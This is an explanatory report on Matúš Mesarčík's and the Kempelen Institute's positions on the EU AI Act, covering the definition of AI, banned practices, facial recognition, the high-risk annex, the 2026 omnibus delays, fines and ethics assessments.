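# Matúš Mesarčík on the EU AI Act, from the 2021 proposal to the adopted law

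## Who Mesarčík is and how the AI Act works

Matúš Mesarčík is a Slovak legal scholar who works on the regulation of artificial intelligence, data protection and cybersecurity. Since 2021 he has written a series of papers, mostly with colleagues, on the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the first amendments followed in July 2026. Mesarčík's earlier papers were attempts to change the draft while the EU institutions were still working on it, and his later ones discuss the adopted law.

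### Mesarčík and the Kempelen Institute

Mesarčík is an associate professor of information technology law at Comenius University and an ethics and law specialist at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT), a research institute, both in Bratislava. He received his doctorate in administrative law in 2020 and became an associate professor in 2025, according to the university's *Research/art/teacher profile of a person*. He also has a master's degree in law and technology from Tilburg University in the Netherlands. According to his KInIT staff page, *Matúš Mesarčík*, he used to be a privacy consultant at a law firm and now advises public authorities on data protection, AI governance and cybersecurity.

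KInIT also credits him with Slovakia's first university textbook on AI regulation. This is almost certainly *Právo a umelá inteligencia* ("Law and Artificial Intelligence"), by Mesarčík, Gyurász and five colleagues, which the Comenius law faculty published in 2024.

He has also helped carry out the Act. KInIT lists him as a member of the expert group on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a document that helps developers of large AI models comply. The Slovak conference organiser ITAPA describes him in *Matúš Mesarčík* as the only Slovak on the AI Advisory Forum, which advises the European Commission on applying the Act. The Commission appointed the forum on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). The Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* puts the membership at 174, out of more than 700 applicants.

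KInIT's first contribution to the debate was a ten-point position paper of September 2021, *Stance on the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (the "2021 stance"). In it, Mesarčík, Soľárová and colleagues describe KInIT as an independent non-profit institute whose business and academic partners put AI systems to practical use. The demands reflect both KInIT's independence and these partnerships, as they are stricter than the Commission's draft on deepfakes and more permissive on facial recognition in public places. KInIT presented the paper as combining ethics with "the pragmatic implementation of AI systems in real life".

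The institute discussed the proposal internally and surveyed its experts, and four authors wrote up the result. They published no survey questions or figures in the paper, so a reader cannot tell how many of KInIT's researchers backed each of the ten demands. Mesarčík was the legal specialist of the four. Sára Soľárová, a research intern, had just written a bachelor's thesis on the social impact of deepfakes, and Juraj Podroužek is a philosopher who works on AI ethics. Mária Bieliková, KInIT's chief executive, had sat on the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. In 2020 that group wrote the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a voluntary ethics checklist. One of the ten demands is that the Act acknowledge ALTAI and make an assessment of ethical risks compulsory, so the authors were arguing for building on work by Bieliková's former group. They disclose her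 membership in their biographical notes.

The university counts 114 publications by Mesarčík in all. These are the main ones on the Act:

- **September 2021:** the 2021 stance, with Soľárová, Podroužek and Bieliková. Addresses the Commission's draft.
- **2023:** "Reconsidering the regulation of facial recognition in public spaces", with the same three and Adrián Gavorník. Draft.
- **September 2023:** "On defense of 'ethification' of law", with Podroužek and Gavorník, on how ethics can help companies comply with EU digital laws. Draft.
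- **October 2023:** KInIT's position paper on generative AI (the "2023 stance"), with Natália Slosiarová, Podroužek and Bieliková. Drafts.
- **2024:** the textbook. It reached the university's repository on 13 June 2024, a month before the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal.
- **2024:** an article with Ervín Šimko on the Act and cybersecurity in public administration. Adopted law.
- **2025:** "Regulating AI for a truthful tomorrow", with Slosiarová, on disinformation. Adopted law.

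### How the Act works

Lawyers usually describe the Act as having four risk levels. The highest covers practices the Act bans, such as social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour and treats them worse for it. The second covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants' CVs. Companies may sell these in the EU only if they meet a long list of requirements. The third covers uses of AI that must be disclosed. For example, anyone who publishes a deepfake (a realistic fake image, recording or video) must say that it is artificial. All other systems, such as spam filters, are minimal-risk, and for these the Act does little more than encourage voluntary codes of conduct.

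Šimko and Mesarčík point out in *Vplyv regulácie umelej inteligencie na legislatívu kybernetickej bezpečnosti vo verejnej správe* (2024) that the vast majority of the Act's requirements concern the second level, high-risk systems. A company's obligations therefore depend heavily on whether its product falls into that class. A system may be high-risk because it is, or is part of, a product that already needs safety approval under other EU laws, such as a toy or a medical device. Otherwise, the provider has to check Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and border control.

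The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can write text, answer questions or produce computer code, and which other companies can build into thousands of products. These models have no single intended use, so they have no obvious place in a scheme that sorts systems by purpose. The Commission's 2021 draft had no separate chapter on them. Negotiators later added the category, at first under the name "foundation models". The adopted Act places duties directly on the companies that develop these models, with heavier duties for models that pose "systemic risk".

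For high-risk systems, the Act works as product-safety law. Šimko and Mesarčík compare it to the rules for medical devices and electronics, which a manufacturer must satisfy before the product goes on sale. The central step is the conformity assessment. The provider of a CV-ranking tool, for example, must show, among other things, that its data are accurate and representative and that it has a process for detecting bias. It must draw up technical documentation and check the system against the requirements before putting it on the market. In many cases the provider does this check itself; in others an outside organisation, a "notified body", takes part. Technical standards are meant to make the task manageable, because a provider that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law.

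This design aims to catch faults before anyone is harmed. It also relies heavily on companies to judge their own products, and Šimko and Mesarčík note how much responsibility this leaves with the companies.

Most of the duties fall on providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, which use them in their own work. If a firm in California sells a CV-ranking tool to a bank in Bratislava, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer, and both must comply. Importers and distributors have duties too. The Act applies to providers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based, and to providers and deployers outside the EU when people inside it use their systems' output. It does not apply to purely military systems, to AI that scientists develop for research, or to private, non-professional use. Most open-source systems that are not high-risk are also exempt.

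### From the 2021 proposal to the law in force

The Council, where the governments of the member states sit, and the directly elected European Parliament must both agree to an EU law of this kind. The Council settled its position on the Commission's draft in December 2022, and Parliament voted on its position in June 2023. KInIT's paper on generative AI came out in October 2023, during the final negotiations, and the two sides reached a political agreement that December. The finished Act is dated 13 June 2024.

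The AI Act's rules were to start applying in stages, most of them by 2 August 2026, but the high-risk rules were postponed. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital laws that would give businesses more time, as Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported. Parliament and Council agreed on the AI part on 7 May 2026. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply.

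The legislators gave two main reasons in the preamble: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and the bodies meant to carry out assessments. Companies would have had to prove compliance without the tools the Act assumes they have.

The dates now run as follows:

| Date | Rules that start to apply | What the omnibus did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, bans, duty to promote staff's knowledge of AI | Softened the last of these |
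| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose models, governance, penalties | Left the date alone |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including disclosure of deepfakes | Left the date alone |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI for sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images; marking of AI-generated content by systems on sale before August 2026 | Added the ban and the extra time for marking |
| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models on the market before August 2025 | Left the date alone |
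| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems under Annex III | Moved it from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems in products under other safety laws | Moved it from 2 August 2027 |

In early December 2026, the bans, the rules for general-purpose models and the transparency duties apply, but the requirements for high-risk systems do not. Those requirements are the largest part of the Act and the subject of much of KInIT's criticism.

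The delay also exempts more systems, because high-risk systems already in use when the rules start to apply need not comply until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Under the original timetable, a recruitment tool released to private employers in autumn 2027 would have had to comply from its first day. It is now exempt until its design changes significantly. KInIT warned in 2021 of such a "double-track effect", with one regime for old systems and another for new ones, and the omnibus adds sixteen months of products to the old systems.

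Some of the amendments go beyond timing. The new ban covers companies that market a system intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers companies whose systems foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards, and anyone who uses a system for that purpose. Employers no longer have to ensure that staff have sufficient "AI literacy", only to support its development. Providers and deployers of any AI system may now, in exceptional cases, process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could do so. The definition of a safety component is narrower, so a function that only adds convenience or improves performance does not make a product high-risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*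 (2026) also lists simpler paperwork for small and medium-sized companies, which the omnibus extends to somewhat larger firms.

Supervision has shifted towards the European Commission, whose AI Office now has sole charge of most AI systems made by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model or by a company in the same corporate group. The Office also supervises AI that is part of the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises and impose fines, and a company that obstructs it may face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

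*The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data protection, treats the omnibus as a targeted intervention that leaves the Act's core obligations and philosophy untouched. *AI Omnibus* (2026), from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil-society group, argues that negotiators rejected some of the most dangerous proposals but that the law still rolls back protections of fundamental rights and sets a worrying precedent. The think tank has the better case on the text of the high-risk requirements, since most of them survive. But the requirements won't yet protect a person whom an algorithm turns down for a job in 2027, and people affected by systems that benefit from the later cut-off may go without that protection for years.

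All of Mesarčík's texts listed above predate the omnibus law. In 2024, Šimko and Mesarčík still expected the Act to phase in between 2025 and 2027.

Slovakia, Mesarčík's own country, shows why the timetable slipped. Member states had to designate their supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum listed five countries that had notified the Commission of a central contact point and three whose decisions were not yet final. Slovakia was in neither group. In August 2026, Teraz.sk's *Vláda* (2026) reported that the Slovak investment ministry is to coordinate AI oversight under a law due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

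## What the law should cover and what it should ban

If a system falls outside the Act's definition of AI, its provider has no duties under the Act, however harmful the system can be. KInIT's ten demands of 2021 therefore began with the definition. The second demand dealt with the banned practices and the eighth with facial recognition, on which the institute took its most controversial position.

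### The definition of AI

Under the 2021 proposal, software counted as AI if it was built with a technique listed in Annex I and could generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The annex listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches (such as programs that apply rules taken from human experts), statistical approaches, and search and optimisation methods. Mesarčík and colleagues thought this definition too broad and objected especially to the inclusion of statistical approaches, which a lot of ordinary software uses.

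The table sets their amendment beside the proposal and the adopted Act.

| | 2021 proposal | KInIT's amendment | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Software "developed with" a listed technique | Software that "comprises" a listed technique | No list; the system "infers" how to generate outputs |
| Output | The software can generate outputs | The software "directly or indirectly" influences outputs | Outputs can influence physical or virtual environments |
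| Intelligent behaviour | No test | Binding criteria, such as adaptability or learning, for experts to settle | The system "may" adapt after deployment |

Suppose an analyst at a bank builds a simple tool for scoring loan applicants. She uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate from past loans how strongly income and missed payments predict default. She turns the results into a points table in a spreadsheet, and staff add up each applicant's points. Under the 2021 proposal, this tool is AI because she developed it with a statistical approach and it produces predictions.

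It is unclear whether KInIT's wording covers the bank's spreadsheet. The finished spreadsheet only does addition, so it contains the listed technique if that means the resulting formula, but not if it means the estimation that produced the formula. The phrase "directly or indirectly" doesn't help the bank, because it also covers software that only contributes to an output.

The redrafted definition does not clearly narrow the one the authors called too broad. They wanted to extend the definition to software that uses the techniques, but also to limit it to software responsible for outputs, and these aims conflict. Deleting statistical approaches from Annex I would have met their main objection, but they did not propose it. The criteria of intelligent behaviour would exclude the spreadsheet, which cannot learn or adapt, but the authors left the choice of criteria to experts and did not write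 any into their text. A strict requirement of adaptability would also have excluded powerful models that stop learning after release.

The legislators dropped the list of techniques and made inference the main test of what counts as AI. They mentioned adaptiveness but did not require it, as the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) confirm. The preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The guidelines also exclude basic data processing, traditional chess programs and very simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast.

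If the bank's staff had chosen the points themselves, the tool would now fall outside the Act. The regression version is harder to classify. One passage in the guidelines excludes systems that speed up or approximate established methods, and it names logistic regression, but its examples are weather simulation and satellite bandwidth, which have little in common with decisions about people. Another passage excludes tools that perform no better than a basic statistical rule, such as always predicting the average, and a scorecard that ranks applicants does more than that. The bank could therefore argue for exemption, and a regulator could argue against it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

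For minimal-risk software little depends on the answer. For the bank a lot does, since Annex III covers credit assessment.

### The banned practices

In 2021, the Commission proposed banning harmful subliminal manipulation, harmful exploitation of a group's vulnerabilities, social scoring by public authorities, and, with exceptions, live remote biometric identification by police in public places. The list was "deliberately narrow" to avoid hindering innovation, according to slides published by the Council of the EU.

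Mesarčík and colleagues broadly accepted the list of bans. They wanted more empirical evidence for some of them, because the Commission's impact assessment disclosed only part of it. They also found the wording vague, possibly too wide in places and open to loopholes in others, and asked for guidelines.

The draft banned subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness" that distort people's behaviour and cause physical or psychological harm. The authors thought this might cover marketing algorithms whose choice of advertisements leads to discrimination or a chilling effect, in which people hold back from lawful behaviour. For example, an algorithm might show advertisements for well-paid jobs mainly to men. A woman can't notice an advertisement she never receives, so the influence on her is in a sense hidden, and she may miss out on a job. But a lost opportunity is not obviously physical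 or psychological harm. The authors' example shows more clearly that "subliminal" needed a definition than that the draft would have banned such marketing.

The EU's data protection authorities had the opposite worry. They are the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. Their *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) argued that conditions such as the harm requirement could make the bans "meaningless in practice". The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body, took a position in between. Its *Regulation on artificial intelligence* recommended clarifying that the text targeted harmful manipulation.

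The adopted Article 5 partly addresses each of them. It covers deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones. The harm must be significant, but it can be financial. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

Article 5 also has more bans than the Commission proposed, as *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes. The ban on social scoring now extends to private companies. The legislators added bans on using only profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime, and on building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The text reproduced in Mishcon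 de Reya's *Article 5* also bans systems that use biometric data to infer traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation. The EDPB and EDPS had called for bans on most of these practices in 2021, and some of the bans they wanted were stricter. The 2026 omnibus added the bans on sexual images.

KInIT had wanted guidelines on the bans, and the Commission published them on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply, according to Pingen (2025) in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. They distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which leaves people able to make their own choice. The guidelines are not binding, but the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, based its overview of the bans, *Prohibited practices*, on them.

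### KInIT's case against a general ban on facial recognition

Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance by comparing their physical traits, usually their faces, with a database. The Commission proposed a ban on live police use and classed uses outside the ban as high-risk. Many critics wanted a general ban, but Mesarčík and colleagues thought that would waste an opportunity, because the technology could improve security at airports and sports events and make entry "seamless".

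They compared it to showing an identity card at a building that keeps a log of visitors. They acknowledged concerns about transparency, data processing and chilling effects, but argued that the final Act or existing law, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), could deal with them. Operators would need a legitimate purpose and a limit on how long they kept data. KInIT wanted the Act to treat the technology as high-risk or "restricted".

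The identity card is a poor comparison for much of what the technology can do, because a visitor knows when she hands over a card and can refuse and leave. A camera above a station concourse can identify everyone who walks past, even if they don't notice it. The comparison works better for a gate where people stop and look into a lens.

A year later, the same four authors and Adrián Gavorník made a more careful case in an academic article, *Reconsidering the regulation of facial recognition in public spaces* (Solarova, Podroužek and colleagues, 2022). Soľárová, spelled "Solarova" in the journal, was the lead author. They examined the use of facial recognition for identity checks at airports, entry to office buildings, entry to stadiums, and the monitoring of passers-by on streets. For each use, they asked what could go wrong and what an operator could do about it.

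At an airport, a passenger who refuses a face scan may fear looking suspicious. The authors propose an alternative check of equal standing, human review of disputed matches, and deletion of passengers' data after take-off. The system at a stadium would look for people with a record of violence at that stadium. Fans who object could use a separate entrance, and the operator would store images only of blacklisted people, on a system with no internet connection. An office could automatically erase the data of visitors it turns away.

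These measures mostly fail on a street. The authors ask whether smartphone notifications could warn people before a camera recognises them, but a street has no separate entrance for those who want to avoid the cameras, and letting people avoid them would defeat the system's purpose. They also cite Cologne, where cameras analysed thousands of people a day and less than 0.1% of the recorded material had value as evidence.

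They rated how well four countermeasures would work:

| Risk | Countermeasure | Airports, offices and stadiums | Streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| People don't know about the system | Inform them before they enter | Good | Poor |
| People have no choice | Provide a separate entrance | Good | Poor |
| Operators reuse the data | Store it for less time and log its use | Good | Good |
| People lose their say | Keep traditional identification available | Good | Poor |

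The authors therefore distinguish semi-open public spaces, where people expect some control on entry, from open ones such as streets and squares, and they want the law to regulate the two differently. They do not explicitly call for a ban on using the technology in the street. But they accept that a ban is reasonable when no countermeasure can balance a technology's risks, and their own ratings for streets come close to meeting that condition.

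The ratings are judgements by the authors, who tested none of the countermeasures. The authors declare that Innovatrics, which develops facial recognition, is one of KInIT's partners. The 2021 stance does not name the company. The partnership is a reason to want independent evidence for the "good" ratings, though it doesn't refute the argument about entrances.

### The case for a ban

In their joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS called for a general ban on automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible places, whether by face, gait, voice or any other biometric signal. Their examples of the problem include airports, which are one of KInIT's main examples of a benefit. A system there processes the data of huge numbers of passengers to identify a few, and the opinion said nobody had yet solved how to properly inform people. This is awkward for KInIT, which relies on the GDPR, because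 the national regulators who enforce the GDPR sit on the EDPB.

They also disagreed with the limits the Commission had set on the ban. They argued that identifying protesters from recordings can deter people from demonstrating just as live identification can, and that private security firms threaten privacy as much as the police do. They distrusted exceptions for serious crime because there will almost always be enough suspects to justify running the system continuously. The heads of the two bodies said that remote identification means "the end of anonymity" in public places, Computer Weekly reported.

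Campaigners went further in an open letter that EPIC (2021), an American privacy group, published on 7 June 2021 with more than 175 other signatories. The version published by the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, *Open letter calling for a global ban on biometric recognition technologies*, lists stadiums and transport hubs among the places where use must stop. The signatories argue that no technical or legal safeguard could fully remove the threat, and that greater accuracy would make the systems more effective for surveillance. They also argue that the mere existence of the tools creates an incentive for "function creep", the gradual use of a system for purposes beyond its original one. As an example of growing private use, they describe companies that compile lists of "suspicious" people and share them among clients.

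KInIT and the campaigners disagree less about airports than they appear to. The letter is mainly about identification, in which a system searches for one face among many. A passport gate usually performs verification, comparing the traveller with the photograph in her own passport. The campaigners object to verification mainly when it relies on large central databases that someone could reuse. They do disagree with KInIT about stadium blacklists, because these require a search through many faces.

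KInIT and the campaigners disagree about whether safeguards still work once the equipment is in place. A stadium that installs cameras to exclude violent fans can later add shoplifters to the list, or people the police want to question, without changing the cameras. Visitors can see whether there is a separate entrance, but not whether the operator deletes their data or who is on the list. KInIT's case therefore depends on inspectors who check these things for as long as the system runs. Solarova and colleagues call for audits and oversight bodies, but the campaigners believe that no oversight could reliably prevent abuse.

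Giuseppe Mobilio, a legal scholar in Florence, shares KInIT's reluctance to ban but has less confidence in existing law. Mobilio (2023), in *Your face is not new to me*, studies live facial recognition by police and treats a ban as a last resort, for cases where no conditions can make the technology compatible with fundamental rights. But he found no European legislation that directly regulated facial recognition. He cites the Bridges case, in which the Court of Appeal in London found in 2020 that the rules left South Wales police too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The Italian data protection authority found no legal basis for a live system developed for the interior ministry. Both decisions support regulation over reliance on the general law, and also show that a regulator or court can stop a badly governed system.

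### What the adopted Act permits

The legislators rejected a general ban. Police may use live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places only for three purposes, which SAIG summarises: to search for missing people and victims of certain serious crimes, to prevent a specific and serious threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law must first permit such use, and a member state may keep a complete ban. Police also need approval from a court or independent authority for each use, though in an emergency they can start without it and apply within 24 hours.

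This ban does not stop police from searching recorded footage for a face, or a stadium owner from checking fans against a blacklist where data protection law allows it. The Act classes both uses as high-risk. Zulehner (2024) concludes in *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a student paper from the University of Vienna, that the ban is less strict than it looks because its scope is limited and its exemptions are broad. The omnibus has temporarily weakened protection further by delaying the rules for high-risk systems in law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until December 2027 the GDPR and its counterpart for police provide most of the protection.

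This outcome is much closer to KInIT's recommendation than to the joint opinion, but the Act does not adopt the distinction between open and semi-open spaces. A place is publicly accessible "regardless of whether certain conditions for access may apply", so police face the same limits on live identification in a stadium that requires a ticket as on a street. Border controls and offices open only to staff do not count as publicly accessible.

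Records of actual use could help settle the dispute. The Act requires national authorities to report each year on live police use, and the Commission to publish combined figures. The most useful figures would be how many faces are scanned for each correct match, how many people are wrongly stopped, and how often judges refuse permission. The Cologne figure is relevant to whether such surveillance is proportionate, but not to whether safeguards last. To find that out, inspectors would have to follow the same installations for years, recording who was added to the watchlists, whether operators deleted data on time and how many visitors used the alternative entrance. KInIT's position would be stronger if stadium lists stayed confined to violent fans, and the campaigners' would be stronger if the lists steadily grew to cover other people and purposes. The campaigners' letter already reports abuses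 in about fifteen countries, including Italy and Slovenia, where EU data protection law applies. The Act's annual reports won't provide this evidence for stadiums because they don't cover private operators.

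## Which systems are high-risk and what they must do

Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, matters more to most companies than the list of bans. In 2021 KInIT asked for a longer annex and a quicker way to extend it. It also wanted some duties for older systems, fines for public authorities, and a compulsory assessment of ethical risks, which Mesarčík later defended in an academic article.

### Environment, transport and the attention economy

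Mesarčík and colleagues wanted Annex III to cover the environment. Their example was a system that uses excessive computing power, and so causes carbon emissions, for a marginal gain in performance. The example fits the annex badly because Annex III classifies systems by use, and a wasteful translation model consumes the same electricity whatever it translates. An environmental area might cover software that controls flood barriers, but it would not cover the translation model.

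The legislators added no such area. Developers of general-purpose models must document how much energy their models use, and Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct on environmental impact.

On transport, the draft covered only safety components in the management of road traffic. The authors thought this would leave out some high-risk systems, though they named none. The wording was narrow because cars, aircraft, ships and trains already need approval under their own EU safety laws, and the Act mostly leaves its requirements to be added through those laws. The adopted text, which Šimko and Mesarčík quote, keeps road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and adds critical digital infrastructure but no other form of transport.

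The "attention economy" was the boldest of the three additions. The authors argued that a social media company's AI should count as high-risk if the company gives disinformation a platform and profits from the attention. They proposed treating systems that fall outside the ban on subliminal techniques like biometrics, where a use that isn't banned can still be high-risk. But whether a feed spreads disinformation depends largely on what people post after the conformity assessment. The adopted annex covers systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, which leaves out a feed designed only to keep people scrolling.

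The final list is weaker than the draft in one respect. The Commission's 2021 proposal treated every system with a listed use as high-risk. Under the adopted Article 6, a provider may exempt its system if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that converts CVs into a standard format could be exempt, unless it also profiles the applicants. The provider must document its assessment.

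### A faster way to add new areas

Under Article 7 of the draft, the Commission could add new uses to Annex III by delegated act, but only within the areas already listed. For example, it could add another kind of hiring software to the employment area. To add a new area, it would have to propose an amendment, which Parliament and the Council would have to pass.

KInIT warned that the Commission might force new systems into areas where they did not belong, or that risky systems might stay on the market for years while the legislators deliberated. It recommended the method used under the eIDAS Regulation, the EU's 2014 law on electronic identification. In 2015 the Commission used an implementing regulation, which is quicker to adopt, to set the technical specifications for the law's "assurance levels", the degrees of confidence that a person is who she claims to be.

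The comparison with eIDAS has a legal weakness. Parliament and the Council had already written the assurance levels into eIDAS, and the Commission only supplied the technical detail, whereas a new area in Annex III would extend the AI Act to companies it had not covered before. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the legislators to delegate power only over "non-essential elements" of a law, and a law's scope is hard to describe as non-essential. The Slovak government's *SK comments Articles 1-29* (2021) invoked this limit even against the narrower power in the draft, and proposed asking the Council's lawyers for an opinion.

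The final Article 7 keeps the restriction. The Commission may add a use if it falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. It may remove uses too. It must review the list every year. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on whether the annex needs new areas.

The omnibus is some evidence against KInIT's worry about delay. It entered into force about eight months after it was proposed, even though legislators added a new ban. But they were working against a deadline, and the original Act took more than three years.

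### Systems already in use

KInIT objected to the "double-track effect", but it accepted that an existing system could hardly meet requirements about how its developers had collected data or looked for bias. It wanted existing systems to meet the requirements that a provider can still fulfil later, such as drawing up technical documentation, monitoring the system in use and reporting serious incidents.

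Providers could object that they sold these systems lawfully and should not face new duties afterwards. The authors themselves asked the Commission to consider legal certainty. The objection is somewhat persuasive for documentation, since the engineers who built a system in 2019 may have left without recording how they trained it. It is much less persuasive for incident reporting, which doesn't depend on past records.

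The legislators did not adopt this middle course. Under Article 111, the high-risk duties apply to older systems sold to private companies only after a significant change, and then in full. The legislators were stricter with the EU's own large databases, such as Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints. The draft largely exempted AI in the existing databases, but the adopted Act requires it to comply by the end of 2030.

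Both KInIT and the Slovak government had asked for a definition of "significant change". The preamble now equates the term with "substantial modification", which the Act defines: a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The definition fits older systems poorly because they never had an initial conformity assessment. Suppose a company retrains its old recruitment tool every month on new applications. Nobody recorded which changes were planned, so the company's lawyers can argue that monthly retraining is how the tool has always worked, while a regulator can argue that the tool is no longer the same. The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on the term.

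### Fines on public authorities

The GDPR lets each member state decide whether regulators may fine public authorities. According to Mesarčík and colleagues, 21 states had used this option to exclude or alter such fines. The Commission put a similar option in the AI Act, and Mesarčík and colleagues expected many states to use it too. They accepted that some legal systems do not allow such fines, but wanted the exception to be as narrow as possible.

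They argued that the Act binds both public and private providers, and that mistakes in essential public services are especially likely to violate people's rights. They added that public bodies should set an example of compliance and that taxpayers are entitled to know when they fail. The usual objection to fining a public authority is that it moves money from one public account to another, and may take it from a service people depend on. The taxpayers' right to know does not answer this objection, because a regulator can publish its findings or order an authority to stop using a system without fining anyone. The argument from equal treatment is better, because a private clinic and a public hospital may use the same software on similar patients, and it is hard to see why only the clinic should risk a fine.

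The adopted law did not follow KInIT's position. Article 99 lets each member state decide how far its authorities can be fined, and Slovakia is to make that choice in its planned implementing law. The EU was stricter with its own institutions, which the European Data Protection Supervisor can fine up to €1.5 million for using a banned practice.

Companies face much larger fines. Šimko and Mesarčík put the maximum at €35 million or 6.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the adopted Act sets the percentage at 7%. They also apply the top fine to breaches of the data requirements, for which the adopted Act sets a maximum of €15 million or 3%. They may have worked from an earlier draft, since their footnote cites Article 71, which set out the fines in the 2021 proposal.

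### The demand for a binding ethics assessment

In the 2021 draft, ethics appeared only in the preamble, which is not binding. The explanatory memorandum briefly mentioned ALTAI and the Commission expert group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. KInIT wanted the preamble to recognise ALTAI. It also wanted Article 43 to require providers to assess ethical risks as part of the conformity assessment. Under that change, a provider that skipped this step could not have lawfully sold its system.

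ALTAI is a long questionnaire with no pass mark. It covers seven topics: human oversight, robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. For a CV-ranking tool, the legal requirements cover matters such as accuracy, bias and documentation. An ethics assessment could also examine whether applicants will start writing their applications to suit the tool, or whether recruiters will lose the habit of reading them.

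Mesarčík, Podroužek and Gavorník (2023), in *On defense of "ethification" of law*, developed the argument for such assessments. By "ethification" they mean the spread of moral principles and values through legal discourse, including into rules that authorities can enforce on industry. Their argument has four steps:

1. Organisations often leave ethics out when they adopt new technology, although it could benefit both them and society.
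2. EU law already makes organisations assess risks. The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before certain risky uses of personal data, and the draft AI Act required a conformity assessment.
3. An ethics-based assessment is in line with both requirements, so it can help a company comply.
4. It also reveals things that a purely legal check would not. To show this, the authors take facial recognition, for which both legal assessments would be mandatory. They identify the people affected, map where the data go, and list the risks with a countermeasure for each.

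The third step supports less than KInIT demanded in 2021. If an ethics assessment already fits the law, companies are free to carry one out, but that doesn't show they should be required to. The argument for a requirement has to rest on the first step, that companies often don't carry out these assessments. In an article for the American Chamber of Commerce in Slovakia, Podroužek and Gavorník told companies that such assessments make their systems more accurate and win them loyal customers. If so, many companies should be willing to carry them out without a legal requirement.

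KInIT's demand, if it had become law, would also have left most providers to assess their own ethics, because most conformity assessments are internal, as the Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* notes. In the project that KInIT's *Innovatrics* describes, by contrast, a team of specialists including all three authors used ALTAI and a series of workshops to look for moral risks in SmartFace, a willing company's facial recognition product.

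### Is ethics too vague, and does it displace rights?

Critics of ethification make two main complaints. The first is that ethics is too indefinite to govern anything. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, lists uncertainty, heterogeneity and dependence on context among the shortcomings of the early ethics-based approach to AI, along with the risk of "transplanting" values from one setting to another. Moraes (2026), in *From Ethics to effective Legal Protection*, adds the second complaint, that ethics has no way to settle disputes. For example, a developer who protects privacy by collecting less personal data may find it harder to detect unfair treatment of a minority. Ethicists can debate which value should prevail, but a court can make a binding decision.

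The other complaint is that ethics pushes out law. Van Dijk and Casiraghi (2020), in *The "Ethification" of Privacy and Data Protection Law in the European Union*, warn that the trend could weaken existing legal safeguards. They describe ethics bodies that present ethics as separate from law but draw their authority from legal sources such as the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. One of their cases is the 52-member expert group that wrote ALTAI, which had a strong industry presence. A company could then point to its completed checklist while a person it has harmed has no right to rely on in court.

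KInIT's proposal stands up fairly well to the second complaint. The ethics assessment would have added to the legal requirements without replacing any of them, and it would have been enforceable. Van Dijk and Casiraghi themselves describe a precedent for this. Researchers with EU grants have to pass an ethics review, and the Commission can withhold the money if they break the rules.

The first complaint is more serious. A law can require a provider to carry out an assessment, but KInIT did not specify what result would count as failure. The maker of the CV tool could record that it disadvantages people who took years off to care for a relative, call this acceptable and start selling it. A regulator would have no grounds to act unless the tool also broke a legal rule.

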